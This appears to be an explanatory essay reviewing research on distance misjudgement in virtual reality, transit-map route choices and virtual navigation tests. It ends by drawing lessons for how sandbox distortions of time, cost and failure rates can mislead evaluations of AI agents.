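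Poor graphics are probably not the main reason people underestimate distances in virtual environments. Creem-Regehr and colleagues report that Thompson and colleagues varied the quality of a virtual scene and found that people judged distances about 50% too short at every level, although some later experiments did find an effect of quality. The Quest 2 has a much sharper display than the Quest, yet Kelly and colleagues found no significant difference in how people judged distances with the two headsets. Pfeil, Masnadi and colleagues (2021) found in *Distance Perception with a Video See-Through Head-Mounted Display* that people underestimate distances even when a headset shows live video of the real world.

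A headset can also draw its images from the wrong viewpoint. It shows each eye a slightly different picture, and an object appears where the two lines of sight cross. If the viewpoint is in front of the wearer's eyes, the lines cross too close. Zhu and colleagues at Meta, which makes the Quest, introduced such errors deliberately. For every centimetre they moved the viewpoint forward, people reached about a centimetre less far for an object 30 centimetres away. Moving the viewpoint back made them reach too far.

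This is good evidence that wrong geometry can distort distance in either direction, but wrong geometry is less likely to explain why corridors look short. Moving the viewpoint by 5.5 centimetres, the largest shift in the experiment, should bring every object closer by that amount, which is 18% of the distance to an object within reach but about 1% of five metres. Lenses set at the wrong spacing for the wearer's eyes could in theory cause large errors at long distances, but people responded to wrong spacing less than the geometry predicts.

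Zhu and colleagues suggest that focus may be part of the reason people misjudge longer distances. Most headsets keep the picture at a fixed focal distance of one or two metres and show everything equally sharply, and both are cues that everything is equally far away.

### Does everything shrink by the same amount?

Compression can reverse the choice between two routes only if it is uneven, as in the copy of the four-junction building. Researchers often report that errors grow with distance, but this would happen even if compression were uniform, because 15% of a longer distance is more metres. Masnadi and colleagues found average errors of 43 centimetres at three metres and 91 centimetres at six, or 14% and 15% of the distance. The 27% shortfall in *Measuring eye vergence angle in extended reality* was also constant across distances.

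Other results, however, suggest that the compression is uneven. In *Thinking Outside the Lab*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) had 60 people in 19 countries judge the midpoints of virtual distances at home, using 11 kinds of headset. Their answers showed a trend towards uneven foreshortening. Li and colleagues also concluded that compression in the virtual mall grew with distance, but their calculation does not establish this. They used the formula *Y* = *kXⁿ*, where *X* is the true distance and *Y* the estimate, and found *n* slightly below 1 for the virtual groups. Their worked examples match a version of the formula with *k* fixed at 1, in which a uniform shortfall would also push *n* below 1.

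The size of the error also depends on direction. *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people underestimated depth in virtual reality but not width. In *Comparison of virtual reality and real environment effects on perception of height* (2025), estimates of height did not differ significantly between virtual and real settings, though they varied widely. A virtual room might therefore look too shallow for its width. The relative lengths of corridors should be less distorted, since a visitor normally looks along each one before walking down it and so judges them all as depths.

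Differences between scenes could be more serious for someone choosing a route. Masnadi and colleagues' participants stopped about 50 centimetres short in indoor scenes and 88 centimetres short in outdoor ones, roughly 11% and 20% of the average distance. Cluttered scenes produced almost the same error as indoor ones, and uncluttered scenes almost the same as outdoor ones. If the two effects add up, distances would be compressed by about 7% in a furnished room and 24% in an empty street. A 70-metre route along empty streets might then seem like 53 metres, and a 60-metre route through furnished rooms like 56, so the longer route would look shorter.

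That calculation applies results for targets a few metres away to whole routes, and the scene effects are only just significant. *Perceived Space in the HTC Vive* (Kelly, Cherep and Siegel, 2017) found no significant difference in verbal distance estimates between a virtual classroom and a virtual field of grass.

People also differ in how much they misjudge distances. Masnadi and colleagues label the spread of their results as standard deviations, but the figures fit their statistical tests only if they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. If so, the standard deviation between people was about 70 centimetres, as large as the average error. Perhaps one person in six therefore tended to walk past the targets, and a correction based on the average would make that person's estimates worse.

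## Do distorted distances change which way people go?

A wrong distance does harm only when someone acts on it, for example by taking the longer of two routes. The experiments on virtual tours gave people little chance to make that mistake, so the clearest evidence comes from schematic transit maps, which show correctly how stations connect but distort the distances between them. Unlike someone on a virtual tour, a passenger sees every route at once, can check the map again at any time, and may know that it isn't to scale. Studies of these maps can therefore show whether people act on distorted distances, but not how often they would after touring a virtual building.

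The best-known example is the map of the London Underground. Its designers draw lines only horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, enlarge the crowded centre and compress the suburbs. Roberts and Rose (2017), in *Map-Induced Journey-Planning Biases for a Simple Network*, describe a choice much like the one between B and C in the four-junction building. From Paddington to Bond Street, the map shows two routes of about equal length, but the one through Notting Hill Gate takes up to 15% longer. About 30% of journeys go that way. Some of those passengers may have other reasons, so one pair of stations can't show how much the map matters.

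### London passengers and the Tube map

Guo (2011), in *Mind the map!*, tested whether a path's length on the map helps explain how many passengers take it. The data came from a survey between 1998 and 2005 that recorded where Underground passengers entered, changed trains and left. Guo measured the map length of 691 links between stations by hand in Photoshop, and took travel times from transport planners' computer model of the morning peak.

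The survey recorded the path each passenger took but not the paths they had rejected, so Guo had to infer the alternatives. Software searched for paths under 85 rules, once with real travel times and once with map lengths. The search with travel times found 77% of the paths passengers had taken, and those paths accounted for more than 90% of trips. Guo then dropped pairs of stations with only one plausible path, which left 18,894 trips between 2,240 pairs, with an average of 3.5 paths per pair.

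Guo then fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard way to analyse a choice among several options. The model gives each path *i* a score *Vᵢ*, which adds up features such as minutes on the train and number of changes, each multiplied by a weight. The probability that a passenger chooses path *i* is

*Pᵢ* = exp(*Vᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*Vⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the paths available. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. When Guo added map length and the number of stations, the weight on minutes in the train shrank by 70%, from −0.554 to −0.169. Much of what had looked like a preference for faster paths could therefore have been a preference for paths that looked shorter or had fewer stations.

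Guo calculated that a 1% increase in a path's length on the map reduced the probability of choosing it by 0.0416%, compared with 0.0194% for a 1% increase in travel time. The ratio of these elasticities was 2.14. It was 2.10 for first-time users and still 1.69 for people who rode the Underground at least five days a week.

Guo's elasticities are a poor guide to how many passengers a new map would redirect, because they imply much smaller effects than the weights in the same model and Guo doesn't explain the difference. According to the elasticities, if designers drew a path 10% longer, its share of passengers would fall from 50% to 49.8%. If an 18-minute ride on one of two otherwise equal paths took 10% longer, that path's share would fall from 50% to 49.9% according to the elasticity for travel time, but to about 42% according to the weights.

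How the map draws interchanges also seemed to matter. It shows some as a single dot and others as two stations joined by a link. Guo estimated that the link at Baker Street discouraged 216 passengers a day from changing there. The dots at Victoria and Oxford Circus were estimated to attract about 960 extra passengers at one station and 515 at the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which gained more. Even 960 is less than 2% of the people who change at either station on a weekday.

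The Victoria and Oxford Circus estimates may even have the wrong sign. Guo first estimated how willing passengers were to change trains at each station using a model that left out the map, then added map length and the number of stations. The estimated willingness rose at Victoria, Oxford Circus and Baker Street. Guo reasonably infers that the map had discouraged people from changing at Baker Street. The same reasoning would mean that it also discouraged them from changing at the other two stations, but Guo concludes that it encouraged them.

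### Is the map really the cause?

In Guo's study, map length predicted passengers' choices better than travel time did. This does not show that passengers often trust the map more than their own experience, as Guo concludes, because the travel-time measure must have picked up something besides experience, perhaps advice from other people. First-time users had no experience of the Underground's travel times, yet their choices depended on travel time about as much as everyone else's, with an elasticity of −0.0200.

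A path that looks short on the map may also look simple, with few bends, and passengers may choose it for its simplicity. Guo's model accounts for the number of stations and changes, but not for how straight a path looks. The comparison may also understate the influence of travel time, because errors in measuring a factor usually make it look less influential than it is. Guo could measure the map exactly, but the travel times came from a model of the morning peak and must have differed from what many passengers experienced.

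A strike in February 2014 was another test of whether regular passengers had found their best routes. It closed 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for all or part of two days. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. After normal service resumed, the share making their usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more among commuters who had travelled differently during the strike than among the rest. Larcom and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the affected commuters had found a journey they preferred and kept to it.

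They also checked whether the map was partly responsible. For each station, they compared map distances with real distances to other stations within two kilometres. This is more informative than comparing distances across the whole map, because the enlarged centre makes the whole map look distorted even where neighbouring stations are shown in the right proportions. Commuters affected by the strike tended to change their habits more if they started or ended their journeys where the map was more distorted. But the pattern was statistically significant at the 5% level in only six of twelve tests. Distortion also increases away from central London, so some other difference between the suburbs and the centre could explain the pattern.

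A commuter who avoids a good route because it looks long on the map never learns its real length, unlike the visitor who walked through C. The commuter may keep avoiding that route for years unless something like a strike forces a change.

### Redrawing the map

Researchers can isolate the map's effect by showing people different maps of the same network. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2017) did this for Washington in *Redesigning subway map to mitigate bottleneck congestion*, aiming to draw passengers away from an overcrowded line. They collected 21,240 route choices online from 3,056 people, using the official map and six altered ones. Drawing the crowded line 20% longer shifted 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points of passengers to another line, depending on the design. The London elasticity would have implied a shift of less than one point.

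These participants had no train to catch and did not know the city, so they probably relied on the map more than real passengers would. In *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?*, Grison and Leprévost compared such newcomers with people who knew the network. They tested 2,482 people from outside France on altered maps of a suburban railway near Paris, and compared the results with earlier ones from Paris and Washington.

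| Who chose the route | Other route drawn 20% longer | Other route drawn 40% longer |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, newcomers | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Washington, frequent riders | +6.0 | +3.9 |
| Paris, newcomers | +2.3 | +5.7 |
| Paris, residents | +3.4 | −1.4 |

(The figures are changes in the share choosing the alternative, in percentage points. For the last one, Grison and Leprévost give +0.6 in their text.)

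The smaller distortion affected experienced travellers' route choices at least as much as newcomers', but the larger one affected experienced travellers less. Grison and Leprévost suggest that people who know a network respond to subtle changes in its map but not to obvious ones. That is plausible but far from established. The increase of 2.3 points among newcomers to Paris was not statistically significant, and the two Paris groups used different materials. Newcomers saw extracts on a screen, while residents used a full printed map. Still, these results give little sign that people who know a network are less affected by a modest distortion.

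Redrawing an interchange had a much larger effect than lengthening a line. On the standard Paris map, 78.9% of newcomers changed trains at Juvisy rather than at Viry-Châtillon. When Grison and Leprévost separated the two branches at Juvisy and drew another line between them, only 36.4% did. However, more than a third of the answers on the maps with altered interchanges contained errors, usually because people had misunderstood the interchange. Some people may have avoided Juvisy for that reason, rather than because the change looked long.

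### A wrong choice without a wrong length

People can also choose badly when the map correctly shows which route is shorter. Roberts and Rose found this using maps of the Docklands Light Railway, a small network in east London. Their two experiments tested 162 and 81 students, most of whom rarely used the railway. Each student planned journeys on a touch-screen with one version of the map, deciding whether a direct train was available and, if not, where to change.

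For eleven of the journeys, the sensible plan was to change at Poplar. The route through Stratford passed eight more stations and was longer on every map, by about 50% on some. Yet students using maps with a straight east–west main line chose Stratford in 17% to 23% of these trials, compared with 3% to 6% for students using a map without this straight line.

Roberts and Rose attribute the difference to direction. On the maps with the straight main line, the track from Poplar to Stratford ran partly eastwards, towards the destinations, but on the better map it ran north-west, away from them. The students apparently put off changing trains as long as theirs seemed to be going roughly the right way. They were planning imaginary journeys, and a real passenger with a flight to catch might take more care. But the second experiment reproduced the effect, and the students had good light and no distractions,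 which real passengers may not have.

This result weakens the case for blaming distorted lengths alone for people's route choices in London, where the map also distorts directions. It also means correcting the lengths in a preview may not be enough to correct people's choices. Roberts and Rose warn that a designer who redraws a map to scale may have to add bends that make its routes harder to compare.

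### Can users tell when a map serves them badly?

Experiments on how people rate maps give transport authorities little reason to expect passengers to complain about a misleading one. Roberts, in *Schematic Maps in the Laboratory*, describes three studies in which people planned complex journeys across Paris 30% to 50% faster with an unofficial map drawn in curves than with the official one. Their ratings of the maps were unrelated to how well they had performed. Many suspected that the curved map was easier but rejected it because they thought it was the wrong way to draw a map.

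Each person in those studies had used only one of the maps, so they could not compare the two fairly. In *Preference versus performance*, Roberts, Gray and Lesnik (2016) therefore had the same people use both. People again planned faster with the curved map, and their preferences were still unrelated to their speed.

People's opinions of a map sometimes match how well they perform with it. In *Radi(c)al Departures* (2016), people planning journeys in Berlin did worse overall with a map based on concentric circles, and they also rated it poorly. Even so, many individuals preferred the map they had done worse with.

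The Docklands students who made more mistakes tended to rate their map lower, with a correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and rating. But average ratings hardly differed between the maps, and the students who had used the existing map ranked it well above the alternatives, although it had produced the most planning errors. Roberts and Rose think people lower their ratings only after repeated, obvious trouble, such as failing to find stations. Someone who plans a detour through Stratford has no such trouble, and nobody told the students that a better route existed.

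The researchers' own basic test also failed to detect the detours. In the first experiment, students scored 92.1% on one planning task with one of the maps that encouraged detours and 91.7% with the map that discouraged them. The score measured only whether students had correctly judged that they needed to change trains. Roberts and Rose found the detours when they looked at where people had chosen to change.

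## Can a virtual test predict how people find their way in real streets and buildings?

A doctor who suspects early Alzheimer's disease may want to know how easily a patient gets lost, because disorientation is one of the earliest symptoms. But testing people in the street takes hours, and some patients cannot walk far. An architect may want to know how easily people will get lost in an unbuilt hospital. Both could use a virtual environment, as the fire officer did, to predict behaviour in the real place.

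A test can give evaluators a ranking of people or designs, or a level, meaning how well each one does. A ranking is enough for a doctor choosing which patients to examine first, but a doctor advising a patient about going out alone needs to know that patient's level.

### Who finds the way best?

Sea Hero Quest is a mobile game in which players study a map of numbered buoys, then steer a boat through lakes and rivers to reach the buoys in order from memory. In *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app*, Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) tested whether scores in the game predict how well people find their way in a city. Participants aged 18 to 30 played five levels on a tablet. They also navigated six routes in unfamiliar back streets. On each route, they studied a map for up to a minute, then looked for three or four doors and gates in a set order while a researcher recorded their path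 by GPS.

People who travelled further than others in the game also tended to walk further for each goal they reached in the streets. The correlation was 0.46 in London (23 people, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.68) and 0.57 in Paris (26 people, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.76). These samples are small but, reassuringly, a different team got a similar result in Paris.

Correlations of this size are useful for screening many people, but they are a poor basis for judging any one person. If scores are normally distributed, the better player in a randomly chosen pair of participants will also do better in the streets about 65% of the time in London and 69% in Paris, compared with 50% by chance.

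Skill with video games does not seem to explain the result. On the training level, where the goal is in view from the start, scores barely correlated with street performance (0.06). The correlation rose with level difficulty, reaching 0.44 on the hardest level.

Coutrot and colleagues also tested path integration, or keeping track of one's position from one's own movement. In the game, players followed a winding river and then chose which of three directions led back to the start. In the streets, people followed a researcher round several corners and then pointed back to the start. A negative correlation between the two scores means that better players tended to make smaller errors in the street. The correlation was −0.23 in Paris, which was not significant, and −0.40 in London, which was borderline significant, with only 19 people.

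The game may still measure path integration. The intervals for both cities include zero, but they also include correlations about as strong as London's for wayfinding. The game's scoring was also crude, with one, two or three stars for each answer. However, path integration depends on judging distances and turns, and people who toured a virtual university building on a monitor had most trouble with the turns on its stairs, so a weaker correlation for path integration would fit that finding.

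Lader and colleagues had 94 participants learn a virtual campus, a virtual town with one-way streets, and a real floor of a university building with 16 objects on it. In each setting, participants pointed to things and rebuilt the layout as a map. In the town and on the real floor, they also tried to take the shortest route between objects. The researchers averaged each person's scores within each setting. After adjusting for age and IQ, these averages correlated at 0.35 to 0.38 between settings.

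The researchers also estimated the common factor behind each person's scores in a setting, which removes much of the noise in the individual tasks. The factor for the real floor correlated at 0.57 with the factor for each virtual setting. An evaluator has only the noisy scores, so the lower correlations between the scores themselves are probably a better guide to what a single test can predict, though they would be somewhat higher if they weren't adjusted for IQ.

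The factors for the two virtual settings correlated at only 0.69, so even two virtual tests rank people somewhat differently. Some of the disagreement between a virtual test and a real one must therefore come from things other than the virtual display, such as the layout or the way people explored it.

Correlations can be much higher in a more varied group. Taillade, N'Kaoua and Sauzéon (2016), in *Age-Related Differences and Cognitive Correlates of Self-Reported and Direct Navigation Performance*, cite an experiment by Cushman and colleagues (2008) that found a correlation of 0.73 between performance in a hospital lobby and in a virtual version of it. The participants included young adults, older adults and people with early Alzheimer's disease, whose navigation abilities vary more than students' do.

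### Older and younger players

A test can rank people of the same age fairly well and still misrepresent the differences between age groups. Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues repeated the London experiment with 20 people aged 54 to 74 and compared them with the younger London group (*Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults*, 2025).

| Task | Younger group | Older group |
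|---|---|---|
| Game, level 6 | 97% | 65% |
| Game, level 16 | 90% | 40% |
| Game, level 11 | 67% | 10% |
| Game, level 43 | 47% | 5% |
| Streets, route 4 | 91% | 83% |
| Streets, route 5 | 88% | 89% |
| Streets, route 6 (hardest) | 74% | 79% |

(The game figures are the share of people who finished the level before an arrow appeared to help them. The street figures are the share of goals that people reached within the time limit.)

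An evaluator who had seen only the game results would have expected the older group to do far worse in the streets, but the two groups did not differ detectably on any of the six routes.

The game and street percentages are not on the same scale. Someone who finds three goals out of four scores 75% in the streets but fails in the game. This may exaggerate the gap between the groups in the game, but it doesn't explain why the gap vanished outdoors, where the older group reached slightly more of the goals on the hardest route.

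The study included so few people that it could have missed a modest decline with age. On the hardest route, the older group had 80 goals to reach and the younger group had 92. If each goal counts as a separate trial, the data are compatible with anything from an 8-percentage-point disadvantage for the older group to a 17-point advantage. The true range is wider because one person's successes are not independent of each other.

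The older volunteers were also unusually fit and alert. They had to be able to walk for about two hours, and they averaged 28.45 out of 30 on a test of general mental ability, compared with about 26.3 for people their age. That could explain why they kept up with the younger group in the streets, but not why they fell so far behind in the game, because the same 20 people played it.

The time limits may partly explain this. On level 11 the arrow appeared after 80 seconds, so a player who steered slowly along the right course would have failed. In the streets, the researchers set limits of 6 to 14 minutes to allow a few mistakes at a reasonable walking pace. With a longer limit on level 11, the same players taking the same course would have produced a figure higher than 10%.

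Goodroe and colleagues doubt that trouble with the touch controls explains the result. They gave the older group extra training in the controls, and everyone finished the training level unaided. In a comparison using data from 286,828 people, the group took about as long on that level as other players aged 50 to 75. Performance on the training level was also unrelated to performance in the streets.

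These checks are weaker than they look. The comparison with other players shows that the volunteers were typical for their age, but people of that age may be slower with a touchscreen than people in their twenties. And if skill with the controls is unrelated to finding one's way in London, any effect it has on the game score is measurement error, which is the problem an evaluator would worry about.

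Older people may also have methods that work only in real streets. Several mentioned checking whether a door number was odd or even, because British streets usually have odd numbers on one side and even numbers on the other. They could not use this method on the virtual lake, which has no door numbers.

If the game put every older player at the same disadvantage, it would understate how well the group navigates but would still rank its members correctly. A disadvantage that varied from person to person would distort the ranking too. Among the older players, only level 11 of the game predicted street performance, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlations for levels 6, 16 and 43 were close to zero or slightly negative.

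Goodroe and colleagues suggest that level 11 was neither too easy nor too hard to separate good navigators from bad ones. That is possible, but the evidence for level 11 is weak. The 95% interval for the correlation, −0.06 to 0.75, includes zero. The reported p-value of 0.03 looks one-sided, since a two-sided test would give about 0.07 for 20 people. With four levels, one could easily have stood out by luck. Medium is also an odd label for level 11 in a group where nine out of ten needed the arrow, although the correlation used the distance people travelled rather than whether they finished in time.

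Virtual tests don't always exaggerate the effect of age. Taillade and colleagues had 32 younger and 32 older adults learn and then retrace a route, either in a real district of Bordeaux or in a replica on a large screen. The older adults did worse in both settings, and the age gap was not detectably different between them. With only 16 people in each combination of age and setting, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the replica showed the same streets as the real test, and its users had five minutes to practise with the joystick. Both may have made the comparison fairer than one between steering a virtual boat and walking along a real street.

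Differences between men and women may also vary between virtual and real settings. In Coutrot and colleagues' experiment, men did better than women by 0.89 standard deviations in the game and 0.59 in the streets, although both sexes reported playing video games for about three hours a week. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap was smaller outdoors. On level 11 of the game, for example, the gap was 0.81 in this sample but 0.40 among 78,724 British and French players.

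In one of Lader and colleagues' analyses, women scored lower than men in both virtual settings. In another, which also adjusted for abilities such as mental rotation, women scored about half a standard deviation higher than men on the real floor, and there was no clear difference in the virtual settings. Because the two analyses adjusted for different things, they do not establish that women do worse than men in virtual settings but better in real ones. If that pattern is real, an employer who hired couriers on their virtual scores would turn away women who would have done better on the job than the men hired.

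### How well, and how fast?

Sea Hero Quest cannot directly predict the level of people's real-world performance, because it measures distance in its own units. To compare levels, researchers have to give people the same kind of task in virtual and real settings and score it the same way.

In *Ecological validity of virtual environments to assess human navigation ability* (2015), van der Ham, Faber and colleagues found that scores from real and virtual routes agreed well on some tasks but not on others. One group walked a route with ten turns through connected university buildings, and another followed a similar route through a virtual brick corridor on a laptop. The two groups did about equally well at recognising landmarks (93% and 90% correct) and at saying how far along the route each landmark had been. But when people pointed to the start and end of the route, their average error was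 58 degrees after the real walk and 79 degrees, not much better than guessing, after the virtual one.

A clinic could probably compare a patient's virtual landmark score with results from real walks, but a virtual pointing score would make an ordinary patient look badly disoriented. Each of these groups had only 19 people, and the corridor was not a copy of the buildings, so part of the difference may come from the place rather than the display.

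Even an accurate virtual copy of a building may not show how well people will find their way in the real one. Kalantari, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Spatial Navigation and Human-environment Interaction in Virtual Reality*, modelled a complicated educational building down to its furniture and signs. They asked 18 people to carry out seven searches in the real building and another 18 to do the same in the copy, using a headset and a joystick. The results differed significantly on every measure, including distance covered, mistakes, time, pointing and how often people noticed signs. Half of each group was over 55, and the researchers found no sign that the discrepancy depended on age. This is further evidence against assuming that older people always do disproportionately badly in virtual tests.

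How long people take in a virtual test depends heavily on how the designers let them move. In *Comparing Pedestrian Navigation Methods in Virtual Reality and Real Life*, Savino, Emanuel and colleagues (2019) had 16 people follow directions along a path on foot and with four virtual methods. A 110-metre stretch took 83 seconds on average in reality, compared with 65 seconds in the virtual version when people teleported and 81 seconds when they walked on the spot. It took 445 seconds with a virtual method that made people stop and turn round whenever they reached the edge of a small tracking area.

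Savino and colleagues chose walking on the spot for their main experiment, partly because its timing had been so close to that of real walking. But in that experiment, which used a slightly different version of the method, people completed virtual routes in 14% to 32% less time than real ones. Some had found that they could jog on the spot or walk through objects.

Later work has not settled how virtual times and distances compare with real ones. In *Designing for Wayfinding in VR*, Mostafavi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) review studies in which virtual and real wayfinding performance correlate, but report mixed results for time and distance. In their own experiment, 142 people completed wayfinding tasks in virtual hospitals, and those who teleported finished faster. A hospital that used such times to plan how early patients should arrive would therefore get different answers depending on whether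 participants teleported.

### Which map, and which way at the top of the stairs?

Designers often want to rank products or layouts rather than people, and Savino and colleagues' main experiment was a test of this kind. Another 16 people followed marked routes of about 420 metres through a district of Bremen and a virtual copy of it, using a paper map or a phone in each.

| Setting and aid | Time moving | Time standing still | Total |
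|---|---|---|---|
| Real streets, paper map | 263 s | 3 s | 266 s |
| Real streets, phone | 284 s | 3 s | 287 s |
| Virtual streets, paper map | 174 s | 56 s | 230 s |
| Virtual streets, phone | 151 s | 44 s | 195 s |

(The times are averages and leave out the time people spent correcting wrong turns.)

The paper map was faster than the phone in the real streets but slower in the virtual ones, so a company that tested only in the virtual district would have chosen the wrong aid. As in the four-junction building, the distortion must have been uneven, and here it favoured the phone. One likely reason is that the researchers had attached a controller to each aid to track it, which made the paper map lopsided and awkward to turn.

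This reversal may be chance, however. Savino and colleagues report no test of it, and the virtual times varied widely between people, with standard deviations of about 100 seconds. Wrong turns also showed no reversal. People made more of them with the phone than with the paper map in both the real streets (5 versus 2) and the virtual ones (13 versus 10), although three people made most of the wrong turns.

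The total time with the paper map was only 14% too low in the virtual streets because two larger errors partly cancelled out. People moved much faster than in reality and stood still about 17 times as long. An evaluator who checked only the total would have thought the simulation more accurate than it was.

In *Virtual reality as a tool to investigate and predict occupant behaviour*, Ewart and Johnson (2021) asked 30 students to find Room 109 in a university building. Half tried first in the real building and half in a virtual copy. At the top of the stairs, they could turn left for the short way or right for the long way. The average times for these first attempts were close, at 46.6 seconds in the building and 43.9 in the copy. But 10 of the 15 students in the copy took the long way, compared with 6 of the 15 in the real building.

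An architect relying on the virtual copy would have predicted the walking time about right but expected most visitors to turn the wrong way. Ewart and Johnson noticed that people turned their heads less in the headset. This may explain the wrong turns, because Room 109 was behind people as they reached the top of the stairs and the room numbers rose towards the right. But with 15 students in each group, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

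The copy was a better guide to where people would hesitate. In both versions of the building, students paused mainly at the foot of the stairs, at the top, and at a corner where they began to suspect they were walking in a circle. Kalantari and colleagues asked people to move a slider to show how unsure they felt. The places where people felt most unsure were similar in the real building and the copy, even though the amount of uncertainty differed. An architect could use such a test to decide which corner most needs a sign, but not to estimate how many visitors will get lost there.

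## Which conclusions survive when the distances are wrong?

A single virtual copy can support some conclusions but not others, as Ewart and Johnson's virtual building did. A simple model helps to show which conclusions hold. It treats a place as a network with a distance on each link, like Chrastil and Warren's labelled graph, then changes the distances and keeps the links the same.

### Reaching a goal, choosing a route, meeting a limit

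Whether a visitor can reach a room depends only on which links exist. Distorting the distances doesn't add or remove links, so an evaluator can still learn from a badly distorted copy that the room is reachable, or that every way out of it passes through the same lobby.

Comparing routes is riskier because it depends on their total lengths. For example, a room might have two routes to the exit. Route A is a single 100-metre corridor, and route B has three 30-metre legs, 90 metres in all. Neither meets a safety rule that limits escape routes to 70 metres.

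| Version of the building | Corridor A | Route B | Shorter route | Routes within 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real building | 100 m | 90 m | B | None |
| Every length at 74% | 74 m | 66.6 m | B | B |
| Long legs at 60%, short legs at 90% | 60 m | 81 m | A | A |

The 74% is the average ratio of judged to actual distance in Kelly and colleagues' headset experiment. As in the four-junction building, uniform shortening doesn't change which route people pick, but a safety inspector who relied on people's distance judgements would approve a route that is 20 metres too long. An inspector who knew the percentage could correct the judged distances by dividing them by 0.74, but this wouldn't work for the uneven copy, where no single percentage applies to every distance.

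A ranking of routes by length can survive uneven compression. If people judge every leg at somewhere between 60% and 90% of its true length, the worst case is that the whole shorter route appears at 90% and the whole longer one at 60%. The ranking is therefore safe if the longer route is more than 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as long as the shorter one. Corridor A would have to exceed 135 metres to look longer than B in every case. Masnadi and colleagues' results suggested milder differences between scenes, with compression of 7% in furnished rooms and 24% in empty streets. The ratio is then 0.93 / 0.76, so a difference of about 22% is enough. An evaluator who can put limits on the distortion can therefore trust large differences between candidates but should doubt small ones.

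A distortion can also add to lengths instead of multiplying them. If each leg appears ten metres longer than it is, A looks like 110 metres and B like 120, and the ranking reverses. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) calls a statement meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every acceptable change of scale. For a ratio scale, such as mass, the only acceptable change is multiplying by a constant. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, and an ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. "B is shorter than A" survives the first kind of change to the leg lengths but not the other two.

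Some comparisons hold even without a ratio scale, as long as the distortion keeps the legs in the right order of length. Someone who has to rest often may care about the longest single leg, which is 100 metres on A and 30 on B. In the unevenly compressed copy these look like 60 and 27 metres, so B's longest leg is still shorter than A's.

### What plays the part of distance in an AI test?

For an AI agent, the links are steps and the numbers are quantities such as time and cost. Some belong to the software around the agent, and others to the people it deals with. The table gives examples for the refund agent.

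| Quantity | How a sandbox might distort it | What the evaluator might get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Looking up an order is instant | Whether the agent meets a deadline |
| Cost | Paid services are free | Which of two agents is cheaper to run |
| Number of steps | Every customer has bought one item | Whether the agent finishes within its step limit |
| Failure rate per step | The payment system never goes down | How many refunds the agent completes |
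| How often a situation arises | Half the cases involve a dispute | The overall success rate |
| Users' patience | Simulated customers wait indefinitely | How many customers give up |
| Penalty for an error | A wrong refund costs nothing | Whether the agent is worth deploying |

Step limits work like the 70-metre rule. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5% of 200 hard tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. (The paper's count for the lower limit is 86 of 200, which would be 43%.) The agent was still making progress after step 100, so the lower figure partly measured the limit. An evaluator who used that figure to predict behaviour under a higher limit would have been far too pessimistic.

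Adding a constant to each step also has an equivalent. In a sandbox, a plan with one 100-second request is slower than a plan with three 30-second requests. If every request in deployment first waits ten seconds in a queue, the plan with one request becomes faster.

A test that measures each kind of case perfectly can still rank two agents in the wrong order if its mix of cases differs from deployment. Suppose one agent resolves 98% of ordinary refunds and 60% of disputed ones, while another resolves 90% and 80%. In a test where half the cases are disputes, the second agent resolves more cases overall, 85% to 79%. If only one case in 20 is a dispute in deployment, the first agent does better, by about 96% to 90%. Anyone who knows the real frequencies can easily correct this error by reweighting the results.

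The comparison with a building is limited because changed quantities can also change an agent's route, which the calculations for A and B took as given. If the real payment system is slow to reply, an agent might assume its request failed, send it again and refund the customer twice. The sandbox's links may show that a second refund is possible, but an evaluator who never saw the agent make one cannot conclude that it won't when replies are slow.

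A simulation may also lack whole links. For example, the bank might sometimes ask for proof of identity, a step that nobody built into the sandbox. Adjusting times or failure rates will not show how the agent responds to that request. Adding random noise helps only partly, since Liu and David report that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real operation.

When the links are right and only the quantities are uncertain, an evaluator can vary the quantities. Liu and David describe how robotics researchers already do this in training, changing the masses and frictions in a simulator so that a robot learns to cope with a range of them. An evaluator could likewise run the refund test with replies taking one second, ten seconds and a minute. If the agent never pays twice in any of these runs, the evaluator can draw the same conclusion without knowing the exact reply time, provided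 it lies in that range.

### Small errors over many steps

Failure rates need separate treatment because their effects compound. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, the agent finishes *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which generalises the earlier calculation for four refund steps. The table compares a sandbox where 0.5% of steps fail with a deployment where 1.5% do.

| Steps | Success in the test | Success in use |
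|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 73.9% |
| 110 | 57.6% | 19.0% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 4.9% |

On two-step tasks, an evaluator would hardly notice the difference between the success rates in the sandbox and in deployment. The gap in percentage points is largest at around 110 steps. At 200 steps it is slightly smaller, but the sandbox overstates success more than sevenfold.

The analogy with distance becomes exact if a step with failure rate *p* has a length of −ln(1 − *p*). The lengths along a path then add up to −ln of the probability of finishing, so the most reliable path is the shortest one. A step with a failure rate of 1.5% is about three times as long as one with a rate of 0.5%, so this sandbox shows every task at roughly a third of its true length.

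The same rules then apply as in the building. If deployment triples the length of every step for every agent, the agent that does best in the test also does best in deployment, however many steps the task has. If it lengthens steps more for some agents than for others, the ranking can reverse. For example, if one agent's failure rate per step rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, its chance of completing 20 steps without failure falls from 90% to 74%. If another agent's rate rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, its chance falls only from 89% to 83%.

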